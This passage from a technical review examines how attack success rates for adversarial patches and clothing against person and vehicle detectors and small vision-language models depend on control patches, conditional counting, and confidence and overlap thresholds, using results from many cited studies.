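| Minimises the class score | 22.4% | 9.6 points | 11.0% |
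| Minimises the product | 60.7% | 47.8 points | 54.9% |
| Minimises objectness | 73.5% | 60.7 points | 69.6% |

The control matters most for the weakest patch, because random noise alone achieves more than half of that patch's raw success rate. The best patch appears about three times as effective as the weakest in the raw figures, and more than six times as effective in both corrected columns.

The last column rests on an assumption that published recall figures can't settle. Each person falls into one of four groups:

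| | Found with the adversarial patch | Missed with the adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|
| Found with the control patch | a | b |
| Missed with the control patch | c | d |

With N people in total, the three ways of counting are

raw rate = (b + d) / N

rate after subtraction = (b + d) / N − (c + d) / N = (b − c) / N

rate among people found with the control = b / (a + b)

Thys and colleagues report the recall for each patch, which gives us a + b and a + c but not the four separate numbers. The 69.6% assumes that c is zero, meaning that the best patch hid everyone the noise hid. If it hid none of them, c would be 12.9% of the people and the rate would be 84.4%. The true rate is probably closer to 69.6%, since a person who is hard to detect behind noise is likely to be hard to detect behind any patch, but confirming this would require results for each person.

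The formulas also show that subtraction never gives a higher figure than the rate among people found with the control. The raw rate is the highest of the three when c is zero, but may not be when c is above zero.

Covering a person with even a plain patch can lower a detector's AP considerably. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) alternately trained patches against the detector YOLOv10 and retrained the detector to resist them. Before measuring any attack, they placed plain grey patches in 11 shades on the test images, which lowered the original detector's AP for people from 0.59 to 0.52. The shade hardly mattered, with a standard deviation across shades below 0.01.

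They then measured each attack by the further drop below the grey result. In the simplest of their four experiments, the mean drop was 0.10 and the largest was 0.16. If they had measured from the clean images, each drop would have been 0.06 or 0.07 larger, and a reader comparing drops from the two baselines could mistake the difference for a stronger patch.

### Subtracting the other failures or leaving them out

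Two proposals from 2026 turn these corrections into named measures. Yuan and Zhang subtract. They rebuild real scenes as three-dimensional computer models, render each scene with and without the patch from the same camera positions, and define attack gain as

AG(B) = ASR_adv(B) − ASR_benign(B)

where B is a group of views, such as all those within a certain range of distances and angles. ASR_adv is the share of patched views in which the model fails, and ASR_benign is the share of unpatched views in which it fails. They need such a correction because they deliberately render difficult views. Each scene gets 2,457 of them, from sweeps over nine settings such as camera angle, distance and zoom.

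Attack gain uses the scene without any patch as its baseline, rather than the scene with a plain patch. It therefore excludes failures caused by a bad viewpoint but still counts those caused by the patch covering part of the object.

Attack gain also has a ceiling. If a detector misses a sign in 30% of unpatched views, the gain can't exceed 70 points. A rise in the miss rate from 30% to 90% and a rise from 0% to 60% both give a gain of 60 points, but the patch in the first case removed six of every seven detections it could have removed. In driving scenes, Yuan and Zhang found that the gain shrank quickly as the view moved away from the one they had used to design the patch. A graph of the gain alone doesn't show whether the patch lost its effect in those views or the detector was already missing the sign without it.

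Liang and colleagues leave the other failures out instead of subtracting them. Their conditional attack success rate (cASR) counts only images in which the model still finds the person behind a grey patch:

cASR = (1/|G|) Σ_{i in G} f_i

G is the set of those images, and f_i is 1 if the model no longer detects the person in image i once the adversarial patch replaces the grey one. In the notation above, this is b / (a + b).

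A raw success rate can overstate the effect of the adversarial pattern, because a grey patch alone can make a model miss a person. Subtracting the grey patch's failure rate can understate the effect when that rate is high. If the model fails in 60% of trials with the grey patch, even a perfect adversarial patch would score only 40 points after subtraction, but its cASR would be 100%.

Their study, a preprint, compares eleven models: six detectors and five small vision-language models. They trained a separate patch against each model with full access to it. The program that applied the patch centred it on the person and made its side half as long as the shorter side of the person's box. They added the patches digitally and scored them on 331 validation images from the same three collections as the training images, and on 999 street scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, which cameras on moving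 cars had recorded. (They also repeated the measurement at other values of γ and τ, which the next two sections take up.)

The researchers narrowed the set of trials before running any model. They kept only images with exactly one person, because vision-language models generally return a single box, and they dropped Waymo's night scenes. They kept 777 of the 5,000 images in the COCO collection. The results therefore provide little evidence about crowded or dark scenes.

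The Waymo results for two of the vision-language models show how much the choice of formula matters. Liang and colleagues report the first three rows below. The other rows follow from those three if a model that misses a person behind the grey patch also misses that person behind the adversarial patch.

| | MiniCPM-V 4.6 | InternVL3-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Found on clean images | 51.1% | 27.6% |
| Found behind the grey patch | 366 of 999 | 305 of 999 |
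| cASR | 9.6% | 35.4% |
| Raw failure rate with the adversarial patch | 66.9% | 80.3% |
| Raw rate minus failures behind the grey patch | 3.5 points | 10.8 points |
| Raw rate minus failures on clean images | 18.0 points | 7.9 points |

For MiniCPM-V 4.6, the measured success of the same patch on the same images ranges from 3.5 points to 66.9%, depending on how failures are counted. The ranking of the two models also depends on the baseline. By cASR, or after subtracting the failures with the grey patch, the attack is more than three times as effective against InternVL3-2B as against MiniCPM-V 4.6. After subtracting the failures on clean images, which is how Yuan and Zhang define attack gain, it looks more than twice as effective against MiniCPM-V 4.6 as against InternVL3-2B.

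The grey patch causes the reversal. It reduced the share of people that MiniCPM-V 4.6 found by more than 14 percentage points, and subtracting only the clean failures attributes that loss to the adversarial pattern. InternVL3-2B found more people with the grey patch than without it (305 versus about 276), so a control patch doesn't always reduce detections.

Liang and colleagues add that raw rates are unfair to precise models, because a model that draws tight boxes may shrink the box when a patch covers the middle of the person and then fail the overlap test, while a looser box still passes. This is plausible, but it doesn't seem to be the main cause in the Waymo images. The two models in the table seem weak rather than precise, since they have the smallest sets there and also the lowest accuracy on clean images.

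### What a conditional rate leaves out

MiniCPM-V 4.6 has a cASR of 9.6%, and its overall rate on the validation images is the lowest of the eleven models. But on the Waymo images it missed almost two thirds of the pedestrians behind a plain grey square. Anyone deciding whether a vehicle can rely on the model needs to know about those failures, whatever caused them. The raw rate is therefore the better measure of how often the system fails, though the conditional rate better isolates what the adversarial pattern adds.

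Conditional rates share a weakness with detector-made reference boxes, which is that each model is scored on its own set of images. A model that detects only 366 of 999 people is probably scored on the large, well-lit ones, which may also be the hardest to hide with a patch. A fairer comparison would use only the images that every model passes, although with eleven models that set could be small.

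Small image sets also make the rates less certain. The 9.6% corresponds to 35 failures in 366 images, and sampling error alone gives a 95% range of roughly 7% to 13%. One of the three validation collections has only 41 images, so a single image changes its rate by about 2.4 percentage points.

Even if a model passes the grey test, the attack may not be the cause of a later failure. In a borderline image, a model that barely detects the person behind grey might miss them behind stripes or a photograph of a cat. A harmless patch with a different pattern would therefore also have a cASR above zero. Researchers could measure this effect by computing the cASR of a second control patch, such as random noise.

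For vision-language models, the wording of the request is also part of the trial. With the wording that Liang and colleagues used to train the patch, MiniCPM-V 4.6 had a cASR of 9.2% on the validation images. With the same patch and three other wordings, the rate was 19.7%, 30.1% and 42.7%. The last rate is well above those of two other vision-language models under the wordings used for their own patches, so MiniCPM-V 4.6's ranking as the most robust of the eleven models depends on how the user phrases the request.

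### Patches on only some of the people

Counting people who have no patch can also dilute a result. Bayer and colleagues place a patch on each person in the test images with a probability of 0.5, so about half have none. They also put the patch at random positions in the image with the same probability, to distract the detector and penalise patches that work only in one kind of position.

Suppose a patch hides 80% of the people who wear it from a detector and has no effect on anyone else. It hides 80% of all the people if everyone wears it but only 40% if half of them do, although the patch is equally strong in both cases.

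A reader who knows that half the people were patched could double a hiding rate of 40% to recover the 80% rate among patched people. AP can't be corrected this way because it depends on how the detector ranks all its boxes across all the images, including any false ones that the randomly placed patches cause. An AP from Bayer and colleagues therefore can't be compared with one from a study in which every person wears a patch.

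Comparisons within their own study are still sound because they fix the random seed, so the same people get a patch in every test, including those with grey control patches, and only the pattern changes. Mixed scenes are also more realistic for a busy street, where few people would be wearing an adversarial shirt. Researchers can keep the mixed scenes and still get a success rate that can be compared across studies by computing it over the patched people only.

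## The confidence threshold: when a weak detection counts as a miss

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, put large printed patches on or around cars and photographed the cars from above. Without patches, their detector gave three of the cars scores above 0.9. With patches, the scores fell to 0.396, 0.315 and 0.288. Whether that counts as hiding the cars depends on the confidence threshold, γ:

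| γ | Cars hidden | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| 0.35 | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| 0.3 | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 0 of 3 | 0% |

Three cars chosen to illustrate a paper can't show how good the patches are. But researchers have scored physical attacks at thresholds from 0.2 to 0.7, so the whole range in this table occurs in practice.

### Why a higher threshold helps one attack and hurts another

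Suppose a researcher tests a hiding attack on N objects. Let sᵢ be the highest score of any box that still matches object i under attack, or 0 if there is no such box. Then

hiding ASR at γ = (number of objects with sᵢ < γ) / N

If N is fixed, raising γ can only add objects to the numerator, so the success rate rises or stays the same. NMS doesn't change this, because removing low-scoring boxes doesn't affect higher-scoring ones.

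For a fabrication attack on N images, let fᵢ be the highest score of any false box in image i:

fabrication ASR at γ = (number of images with fᵢ ≥ γ) / N

For fabrication attacks, raising the confidence threshold γ can only lower the success rate. For example, suppose a hiding patch leaves four people with highest detection scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and a fabrication patch produces one false box in each of four empty scenes, with the same four scores. Raising γ from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the hiding rate from 25% to 75% and reduces the fabrication rate from 75% to 25%.

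A defence can therefore seem better on one kind of error only because its operator changed the confidence threshold γ. *Defending Object Detectors against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing* (2022) avoids this by reporting missed objects and false boxes at the same threshold, 0.5.

The threshold can also change the result for a single image. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) describes a digitally altered image in which the detector finds nothing at a threshold (γ) of 0.5. At 0.25, it still reports boxes, but they have become inaccurate.

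Some success events depend on γ in both directions:

- In the altering attack of Na and colleagues, a higher γ makes it easier to remove the product's own box but harder to get a box with the chosen label, so the rate may be highest somewhere in the middle.
- The fabrication rate of Chow and colleagues compares the number of boxes before and after the attack. Suppose the boxes on a clean image score 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, and those on the attacked image score 0.9 and 0.8. At a γ of 0.3 the count falls from three to two, which is a failure. At 0.5 it rises from one to two, which is a success.
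- Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, set two conditions in their digital tests. The detector had to miss the person in the adversarial shirt and find the person in ordinary clothes. If γ is so high that the detector misses both people, the attack fails.

Conditional rates can fall as γ rises, because γ also decides which trials the researcher admits. Here are invented scores for 100 images with one person in each:

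| Number of images | Score behind a grey patch | Score with the adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

At a γ of 0.3, the detector finds all 100 people behind the grey patch and misses 50 of them with the adversarial patch, so the conditional rate is 50%. At 0.6, it finds only 60 people behind the grey patch and misses 10 of those with the adversarial patch, so the conditional rate is 17%. The raw rate is 50% at both thresholds. Raising γ can also lower the measured rate when the reference boxes come from the detector's own output on clean images, because a higher γ removes some of those boxes. A researcher can avoid this problem by selecting the trials at one γ and using the same trials while varying the γ for the attacked images.

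### How far the threshold moved the results for six detectors

Liang and colleagues scored each of their six detectors at four thresholds, using the 331 validation images and digitally added patches. YOLO-World and the two Grounding DINO models (GDINO) are open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever object the user names in words. The other three have a fixed list of classes. The table gives the cASR at each threshold, with the default threshold in bold. The detectors are sorted by the last column, which shows how many percentage points the rate rose between the lowest and highest thresholds tested:

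| Detector | γ = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDINO-Tiny | 4.5% | 29.3% | – | **63.6%** | 81.2% | – | – | 76.7 points |
| GDINO-Base | 3.6% | 22.5% | – | **54.9%** | 77.4% | – | – | 73.8 points |
| RT-DETRv2 | 34.7% | – | 49.8% | – | – | **61.9%** | 68.6% | 33.9 points |
| YOLO26s | 40.7% | – | 56.7% | – | – | **65.3%** | 67.9% | 27.2 points |
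| YOLO11s | 67.2% | – | 73.1% | – | – | **78.3%** | 83.8% | 16.6 points |
| YOLO-World | 11.1% | 16.8% | – | **18.2%** | 23.1% | – | – | 12.0 points |

The attack success rate rises with each increase in γ for every detector, but by very different amounts. For GDINO-Tiny it goes from 4.5% to 81.2%, while for YOLO-World it only doubles over the same range. YOLO-World is the more vulnerable of the two at a γ of 0.1, but GDINO-Tiny is more vulnerable from 0.2 upwards, and at 0.4 the attack succeeds against it three and a half times as often. The order of GDINO-Base and YOLO-World also reverses as γ rises.

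YOLO26s and RT-DETRv2 also swap ranks between the 0.5 and 0.7 thresholds, but their rates at 0.7 differ by less than one percentage point, or roughly two images. That gap is too small to call either model more robust.

The rows also show roughly how each patch affects the scores. Against YOLO11s, the attack already succeeds two thirds of the time at a γ of 0.1, so most people have no matching box that scores above even this low threshold. GDINO-Tiny still has a matching box above 0.1 for more than 95% of people, but most of these boxes seem to score between 0.1 and 0.4, so its patch weakens detections far more often than it removes them.

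In principle, the operator of GDINO-Tiny could undo most of the attack's effect by lowering γ to 0.1. That would cause more false alarms, which the sweep doesn't measure, so readers can't tell whether 0.1 is a usable setting. A low γ also lets more boxes through, and Liang and colleagues count a person as found if any reported "person" box matches, so some of the recovered detections may be chance overlaps.

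### Which thresholds researchers have chosen

Thys and colleagues scored their cardboard patch at a confidence threshold γ of 0.4, a working point from the detector's precision-recall curve. A working point is the setting at which someone would run the detector, given how many misses and false alarms they can accept.

Xu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.7 for both of their detectors, YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN. They write that a deployed detector needs a threshold that balances accuracy against false alarms, and that at 0.7 both detectors found over 97% of people in normal clothing. The threshold alone therefore caused few misses, but it still affects whether an attack counts as a success. If a shirt lowers someone's score from 0.95 to 0.65, the attack succeeds at a threshold of 0.7 and fails at 0.4.

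Xu and colleagues' printed shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 57% of video frames, against 18% for a shirt printed with a patch made by the method of Thys and colleagues. These figures can be compared because they use the same γ, but the 57% can't be compared with a rate that another paper measured at a γ of 0.4. Xu and colleagues also plot detection accuracy against the threshold for people in normal and adversarial shirts, so readers can look up the effect at the γ they choose.

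Mei and colleagues set the confidence threshold γ to 0.2 in their physical tests on model aircraft and noted that about 0.45 is more common. A low γ is a harder test for a hiding attack because the patch has to push the detection score lower.

Liang and colleagues chose a confidence threshold of 0.5 for detectors with a fixed list of classes and 0.3 for open-vocabulary detectors, because those are the conventional values for each type.

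The detector's working point seems the best of these reasons for choosing a value of γ, provided the researcher picks it from clean images before seeing any attack results. It ties γ to how the detector would be used and keeps the researcher from choosing the value that makes the attack look strongest.

### Why the same threshold can mean different things for two detectors

A detector's scores are calibrated if they match how often it is right. For example, about 60% of the boxes that score about 0.6 should be correct. A detector's scores need not be calibrated, and two detectors can be miscalibrated in different ways.

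Suppose detector B is a copy of detector A that squares every score before reporting it. Five people put on patches:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | ASR at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 20% |
| Detector B | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 60% |

The attack looks three times as effective against B, although the two detectors are equally good at telling people from background. At a γ of 0.25, B outputs the same boxes as A does at 0.5, so the success rate is again 20%. Both detectors would have the same AP, because AP depends only on the order of the scores.

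An open-vocabulary detector's score reflects how well a region of the image matches the word "person", so there is little reason to expect it to be on the same scale as a YOLO model's score. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) required a score of 0.5 from YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 but 0.75 from Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN when choosing the people on whom to place patches during training.

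The choice of threshold can change how the detectors rank in the sweep. At the default thresholds, YOLO11s is more vulnerable than GDINO-Tiny, with a rate of 78.3% against 63.6%. At a shared γ of 0.4, GDINO-Tiny's rate is 81.2%, and the rate for YOLO11s probably lies between the 73.1% measured at 0.25 and the 78.3% measured at 0.5, which would reverse their order.

Neither ranking is clearly right, because custom is a weak reason for choosing 0.5 and 0.3, and using the same threshold doesn't treat the detectors equally if their confidence scales differ. It would be better to set each detector's threshold γ so that they all report the same number of false boxes per clean image, and then measure the attack.

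### Measures that avoid choosing one threshold

A researcher can show the result at every γ instead of picking one. Hu and colleagues made clothes from fabric covered in a repeating adversarial pattern. Three people wore them and turned slowly in front of a camera, indoors and outdoors, which gave 192 frames per garment. The researchers then plotted YOLOv2's recall against γ for each attack. With one person per frame, recall at each γ is one minus the hiding ASR at that γ.

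If one attack's curve is below another's at every point, the first attack is the stronger hiding attack whatever γ the operator uses. Hu and colleagues found that their pattern had the lowest curve. If two curves cross, the ranking depends on which side of the crossing γ falls. The curve shows nearly everything about missed people, but it leaves out false alarms and takes up more room than a single number.

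Hu and colleagues also reduced the curve to a threshold-averaged success rate, which they call mASR:

mASR = [ASR(0.1) + ASR(0.2) + … + ASR(0.9)] / 9

The mASR was 89.3% for a dress, 77.1% for a T-shirt, 28.7% for a skirt and 9.2% for clothing with random colours. When the wearer faced the camera or stood with their back to it, the mASR was close to 100%, which is only possible if the attack works at nearly every threshold. Intermediate values are harder to interpret. The skirt's 28.7% could mean that it hid the wearer at every threshold in about 29% of frames, or that it hid the wearer in most frames but only at the highest thresholds.

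Other researchers measure the scores directly. For digital tests, Du and colleagues define the average objectness reduction rate (AORR). In simplified notation, with sᵢ as the objectness score of object i on the clean image and s′ᵢ as its score under attack,

AORR = (1/N) Σ (sᵢ − s′ᵢ) / sᵢ

To give nearly every object an s′ᵢ, they run the detector with a confidence threshold close to zero and take the highest-scoring box that sufficiently overlaps the original one.

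For physical tests they use the objectness score ratio (OSR):

OSR = mean score of the car in frames with the patch / mean score of the same car in frames without it

A lower ratio means a stronger attack. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) uses both measures and explains that physical tests need the second because two aerial recordings never match frame by frame.

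In the physical tests by Du and colleagues, mean OSR ranged from 0.197 to 0.748. If a car averages 0.9 without a patch, its average with one would be about 0.18 at the lowest ratio and 0.67 at the highest. At a γ of 0.5, the detector would probably miss the car most of the time at the lower average but still find it in many frames at the higher one, even though the patch removed a quarter of its score. Even random control patches lowered the scores. In digital images of a car park, they had an AORR of 51%, against 88% for the best optimised patch.

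Du and colleagues do bring the threshold back in a third measure, the normalised detection rate, which they plot against γ:

NDR at γ = share of patched frames with a score of at least γ / share of unpatched frames with a score of at least γ

Since γ affects both shares, this ratio need not fall steadily as γ rises.

A simpler option is to report the detector's mean confidence. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) uses it to evaluate a defence for aerial detectors, reporting a confidence above 0.90 on clean images and a gain of up to 0.32 over earlier defences under attack. A gain of that size brings a car back into the output only if it lifts the car's confidence past the threshold. With γ at 0.5, the detector would recover every car if their confidence rose from 0.35 to 0.67, but none if it rose from 0.15 to 0.47.

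Mean confidence and the threshold-averaged success rate are almost the same measure. A person whose best matching box scores 0.45 is missed at every γ above 0.45, which is 55% of the range from 0 to 1. Averaging over people and over all thresholds therefore gives

average hiding ASR over all γ = 1 − mean confidence

where a person without a matching box has a confidence of 0. The mASR approximates this with nine thresholds. It gives 0.1 and 0.9 as much weight as 0.5, although few operators would run a detector at either extreme.

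All of these averages can therefore miss the same difference. In this invented example, two patches act on four people who each score 0.9 without a patch:

| | Patch P | Patch Q |
|---|---|---|
| Scores with the patch | 0.05, 0.05, 0.85, 0.85 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 |
| Mean confidence | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| AORR | 50% | 50% |
| OSR | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| mASR | 56% | 56% |
| ASR at γ = 0.3 | 50% | 0% |
| ASR at γ = 0.5 | 50% | 100% |

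Patch P hides two people almost completely and barely affects the others. Patch Q weakens every detection by the same amount, so it hides everyone or no one, depending on γ. A large fall in score may still leave a detection above the threshold. If a patch lowered all four people's scores from 0.9 to 0.55, the AORR would be 39% and the success rate at a γ of 0.5 would be zero. If the scores started at 0.52 and fell to 0.48, the AORR would be 8%, but the patch would hide all four people.

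Woo and Lee argue for AORR on the grounds that it measures the same signal that the patch was designed to reduce. That makes it useful for checking whether the design process worked, but it also means that the attack is graded on its own training goal. They report mAP as well and call the two measures consistent. Their digital results are less consistent than that:

| Patch position | Weather effects in training | AORR | mAP under attack |
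|---|---|---|---|
| On the car | No | 72.59% | 5.98% |
| On the car | Yes | 53.76% | 4.10% |
| Around the car | No | 85.51% | 7.46% |
| Around the car | Yes | 79.37% | 4.93% |
| On both sides of the car | No | 67.43% | 10.85% |
| On both sides of the car | Yes | 66.46% | 5.54% |

Both measures separate these patches from random ones, which left the mAP at 20% or more. But the patch with the lowest mAP, and so the strongest by that measure, has the lowest AORR of the six. Woo and Lee conclude from the AORR that simulating weather during training doesn't help the attacker, although by mAP it helped in all three positions.

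Objectness also doesn't reflect label changes in a detector with several classes. If a patch makes the detector label a pedestrian "teddy bear" but leaves the objectness at 0.9, the AORR is zero even though no "person" box remains. This problem doesn't arise for a detector that only detects cars.

### Models that give no scores

The vision-language models that Liang and colleagues tested give no confidence scores, so it isn't possible to plot a curve of their results across thresholds. The researchers count every valid box as a detection and every malformed answer as a failure. An operator can't reduce misses by lowering the threshold and accepting more false alarms.

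Two of the five models, InternVL3-2B and PaliGemma 2-3B, have something that partly resembles a threshold. They begin each box with a special token, and the attack lowers that token's probability. Liang and colleagues had each model always output its most probable next token, so a box appears only if the opening token is more probable than every alternative. This is closer to a classifier's top-1 answer than to an adjustable threshold. On the validation images, 98.3% of InternVL3-2B's failures and 96.7% of PaliGemma 2-3B's were answers without a box.

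The other three models write coordinates as ordinary text and almost always produce a box. Under their training prompts, Qwen3-VL-2B and LFM2.5-VL-3B never omitted the box, and MiniCPM-V 4.6 omitted it in 0.7% of the counted images. Nearly all their failures are boxes in the wrong place, and a confidence threshold could not define that kind of failure even if the models gave scores.

Comparing these vision-language models with detectors still requires choosing γ, because only the detectors' rates change with it. InternVL3-2B's cASR of 57.7% is higher than the rates of five of the six detectors at their lowest tested thresholds, two at their default thresholds, and only YOLO-World at their highest tested thresholds. MiniCPM-V 4.6, with a cASR of 9.2%, is no longer the most robust model at a γ of 0.1, where both Grounding DINO models have lower rates.

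## The overlap threshold: when a badly placed box counts as a miss

A detector can report a high-scoring "person" box on a pedestrian and still count as having missed them, because the box also has to overlap the reference box by at least τ. Suppose a pedestrian's reference box has its top left corner at (100, 50) and its bottom right corner at (200, 350), in pixels. It is 100 wide and 300 tall, with an area of 30,000. The pedestrian wears a patch on the stomach, and the detector might report any of these boxes:

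| Reported box | Corners | Shared area | Combined area | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head and chest | (100, 50) and (200, 180) | 13,000 | 30,000 | 0.43 |
| Legs | (105, 200) and (195, 350) | 13,500 | 30,000 | 0.45 |
| The patch alone | (125, 175) and (175, 225) | 2,500 | 30,000 | 0.08 |
| The person and a wide margin | (40, 20) and (260, 360) | 30,000 | 74,800 | 0.40 |

At the usual τ of 0.5, none of these boxes matches, so the pedestrian counts as hidden. This is true even if the detector reports both the head-and-chest box and the leg box. Together they cover 88% of the reference box, but the rule applies to each box separately.

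If a reported box lies entirely inside the reference box, its IoU is the fraction of the reference box it covers. At τ = 0.5, it fails if it covers less than half. A reported box that contains the whole reference box fails at the same threshold if its area is more than twice that of the reference box.

The success rate depends on τ in much the same way as it depends on γ. Let uᵢ be the highest IoU between person i and any "person" box the detector reports, or 0 if no such box touches them. Then

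hiding ASR at τ = (number of people with uᵢ < τ) / N

With N fixed, raising τ never lowers the rate. A person with no box has a uᵢ of 0 and counts as hidden at every τ, but a person with a badly placed box counts as hidden only when τ is higher than uᵢ.

*Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) keeps these cases apart in its tests with printed posters and shirts. It counts an attack as a success if the detector draws no box for the person, a partial success if the box covers less than 50% of the person, and a failure if the detector successfully detects them. Coverage isn't the same as IoU, so the wide box in the table, which covers the whole pedestrian, wouldn't be even a partial success under this definition, though it counts as a full success at τ = 0.5. The paper also reports that when a detector did find someone in an adversarial shirt, it tended to produce several fragmented boxes.

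*InvisibiliTee* (2022), which also tests an adversarial shirt, instead counts an attack as successful if there is no detection, a wrong label, or a misleading or incomplete box. Of the 15 digital successes it illustrates, 12 have no detection, two have a badly placed box, and one has the person labeled as a cake.

### Two clothing patterns that change places

Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, measured how much τ matters. They rendered a 3D model of a person in adversarial clothes from 37 viewing angles, against photographs of real places, and ran the images through Faster R-CNN with γ set to 0.5. Their pattern, AdvCaT, resembles ordinary camouflage. They compared it with AdvTexture, the repeating pattern that Hu and colleagues had printed on fabric a year earlier, and with AdvPatch, which is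 Thys and colleagues' patch tiled across the clothes.

| Pattern | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random camouflage | 1.02% | 1.02% | 1.04% | 1.10% |
| AdvPatch, tiled | 69.33% | 72.27% | 75.80% | 85.97% |
| AdvTexture | 1.44% | 21.73% | 87.05% | 99.98% |
| AdvCaT | 95.18% | 99.21% | 99.40% | 99.52% |

At τ = 0.5, AdvTexture is the strongest pattern, just ahead of AdvCaT. At 0.01 it is hardly better than random camouflage.

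The differences between the columns show how much the boxes overlapped the person. With AdvTexture, the best box had an IoU between 0.1 and 0.3 in about 65% of images, and between 0.01 and 0.1 in another 20%. Faster R-CNN therefore nearly always reported a box that overlapped the person, but the box almost never fitted well. With AdvCaT, it usually reported no box overlapping the person.

Hu, Chu and colleagues argue that τ = 0.5 can overstate an attack, since a box that is much too large is still strong evidence that the detector has found the person. They explain that earlier researchers used it because, in photographs of several people, a high τ prevents one person's box from counting as a detection of another. If two people have reference boxes like the one above and stand 70 pixels apart, their boxes share 9,000 pixels and together cover 51,000, which gives an IoU of 0.18. If a patch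 completely hides one of them from the detector, the other person's box still counts as a detection of the hidden person at τ = 0.1, but not at 0.5.

They considered 0.01 too noisy and used 0.1 for the rest of their results. This is reasonable for images with one rendered person, although it also suits their attack, which leads at every tested τ except 0.5.

Researchers still use different thresholds. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) counts an attack as successful if no "person" box has an IoU over 0.5. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) uses a τ of 0.5 and a γ of 0.7, and *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) uses 0.5 and 0.6. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (2025) uses a τ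 of 0.1 and a γ of 0.3, and both lower values make it harder for an attack to succeed. If the best box on a person has a score of 0.65 and an IoU of 0.4, the person counts as hidden under the rules of both 2026 papers, but not under a τ of 0.1 and a γ of 0.3.

In *Using Frequency Attention to Make Adversarial Patch Powerful Against Person Detector*, Lei, Jiang and colleagues (2022) use the hiding formula of Chow and colleagues with τ = 0.5, but misprint the inequality the wrong way round. Read literally, their formula counts a person as hidden if no box has an IoU of 0.5 or less, so a single, perfectly placed box would be a success for the attacker. They report a success rate of only 17.83% on clean images, which suggests that they calculated it the usual way.

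### No box, a box on the patch, or a box elsewhere

Liang and colleagues divide the failures behind their conditional rate (cASR) into three groups. In an omission, the model returns no valid box. In a substitution, it returns a box that has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the patch. In a displacement, it returns a box that matches neither the person nor the patch. The three shares add up to the cASR, apart from rounding. These are the results for the 331 validation images, at τ = 0.5:

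| Model | cASR | No box | Box on the patch | Box on neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 78.3% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 5.5% |
| YOLO26s | 65.3% | 62.2% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| RT-DETRv2 | 61.9% | 53.5% | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| YOLO-World | 18.2% | 15.6% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| GDINO-Tiny | 63.6% | 49.4% | 3.4% | 10.8% |
| GDINO-Base | 54.9% | 29.9% | 10.7% | 14.3% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 9.2% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 8.1% |
| InternVL3-2B | 57.7% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
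| Qwen3-VL-2B | 20.1% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 18.7% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | 55.2% | 53.4% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 14.3% | 0.0% | 5.2% | 9.1% |

The "box on neither" group is broad. It includes a box on an empty stretch of road and the head-and-chest box from the opening example, because that box has an IoU of 0.43 with the person and barely touches the patch.

Liang and colleagues also raised τ from 0.5 to 0.9, which increased Qwen3-VL-2B's cASR from 20.1% to 95.6%, although the model returned a box every time. The cASR rose much less for PaliGemma 2-3B (from 55.2% to 68.6%) and InternVL3-2B (from 57.7% to 62.8%). At τ = 0.5, the attack seems almost three times as effective against PaliGemma 2-3B as against Qwen3-VL-2B, but at 0.9 it succeeds more often against Qwen3-VL-2B.

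The paper's explanation is that a missing box fails at every τ, while a box that exists can pass at 0.5 and fail at 0.9. Most of PaliGemma 2-3B's failures are missing boxes, so they already counted as failures at 0.5. All of Qwen3-VL-2B's extra failures are boxes with too little overlap to pass at 0.9. If a box is the right size but is shifted sideways, τ = 0.5 allows a shift of a third of its width, and τ = 0.9 allows about a twentieth.

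This accounts for the 53.4% of images in which PaliGemma 2-3B returned no box, but not for the rest. If the same images count at both thresholds, about 70% of PaliGemma 2-3B's boxes that passed at 0.5 also passed at 0.9, compared with about 6% of Qwen3-VL-2B's, so PaliGemma 2-3B's remaining boxes must fit much better. Its patch may mainly suppress the token that opens a box and have little effect on the coordinates when a box does appear. Qwen3-VL-2B may also draw looser boxes in general, which its accuracy on clean images at τ = 0.9 would show.

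The comparison is approximate because τ, like γ, also affects which images the cASR counts, and a stricter threshold should admit fewer. If the researchers had kept the images chosen at 0.5, some of the rise would come from boxes that already overlapped too little to meet the 0.9 threshold when the object was behind plain grey.

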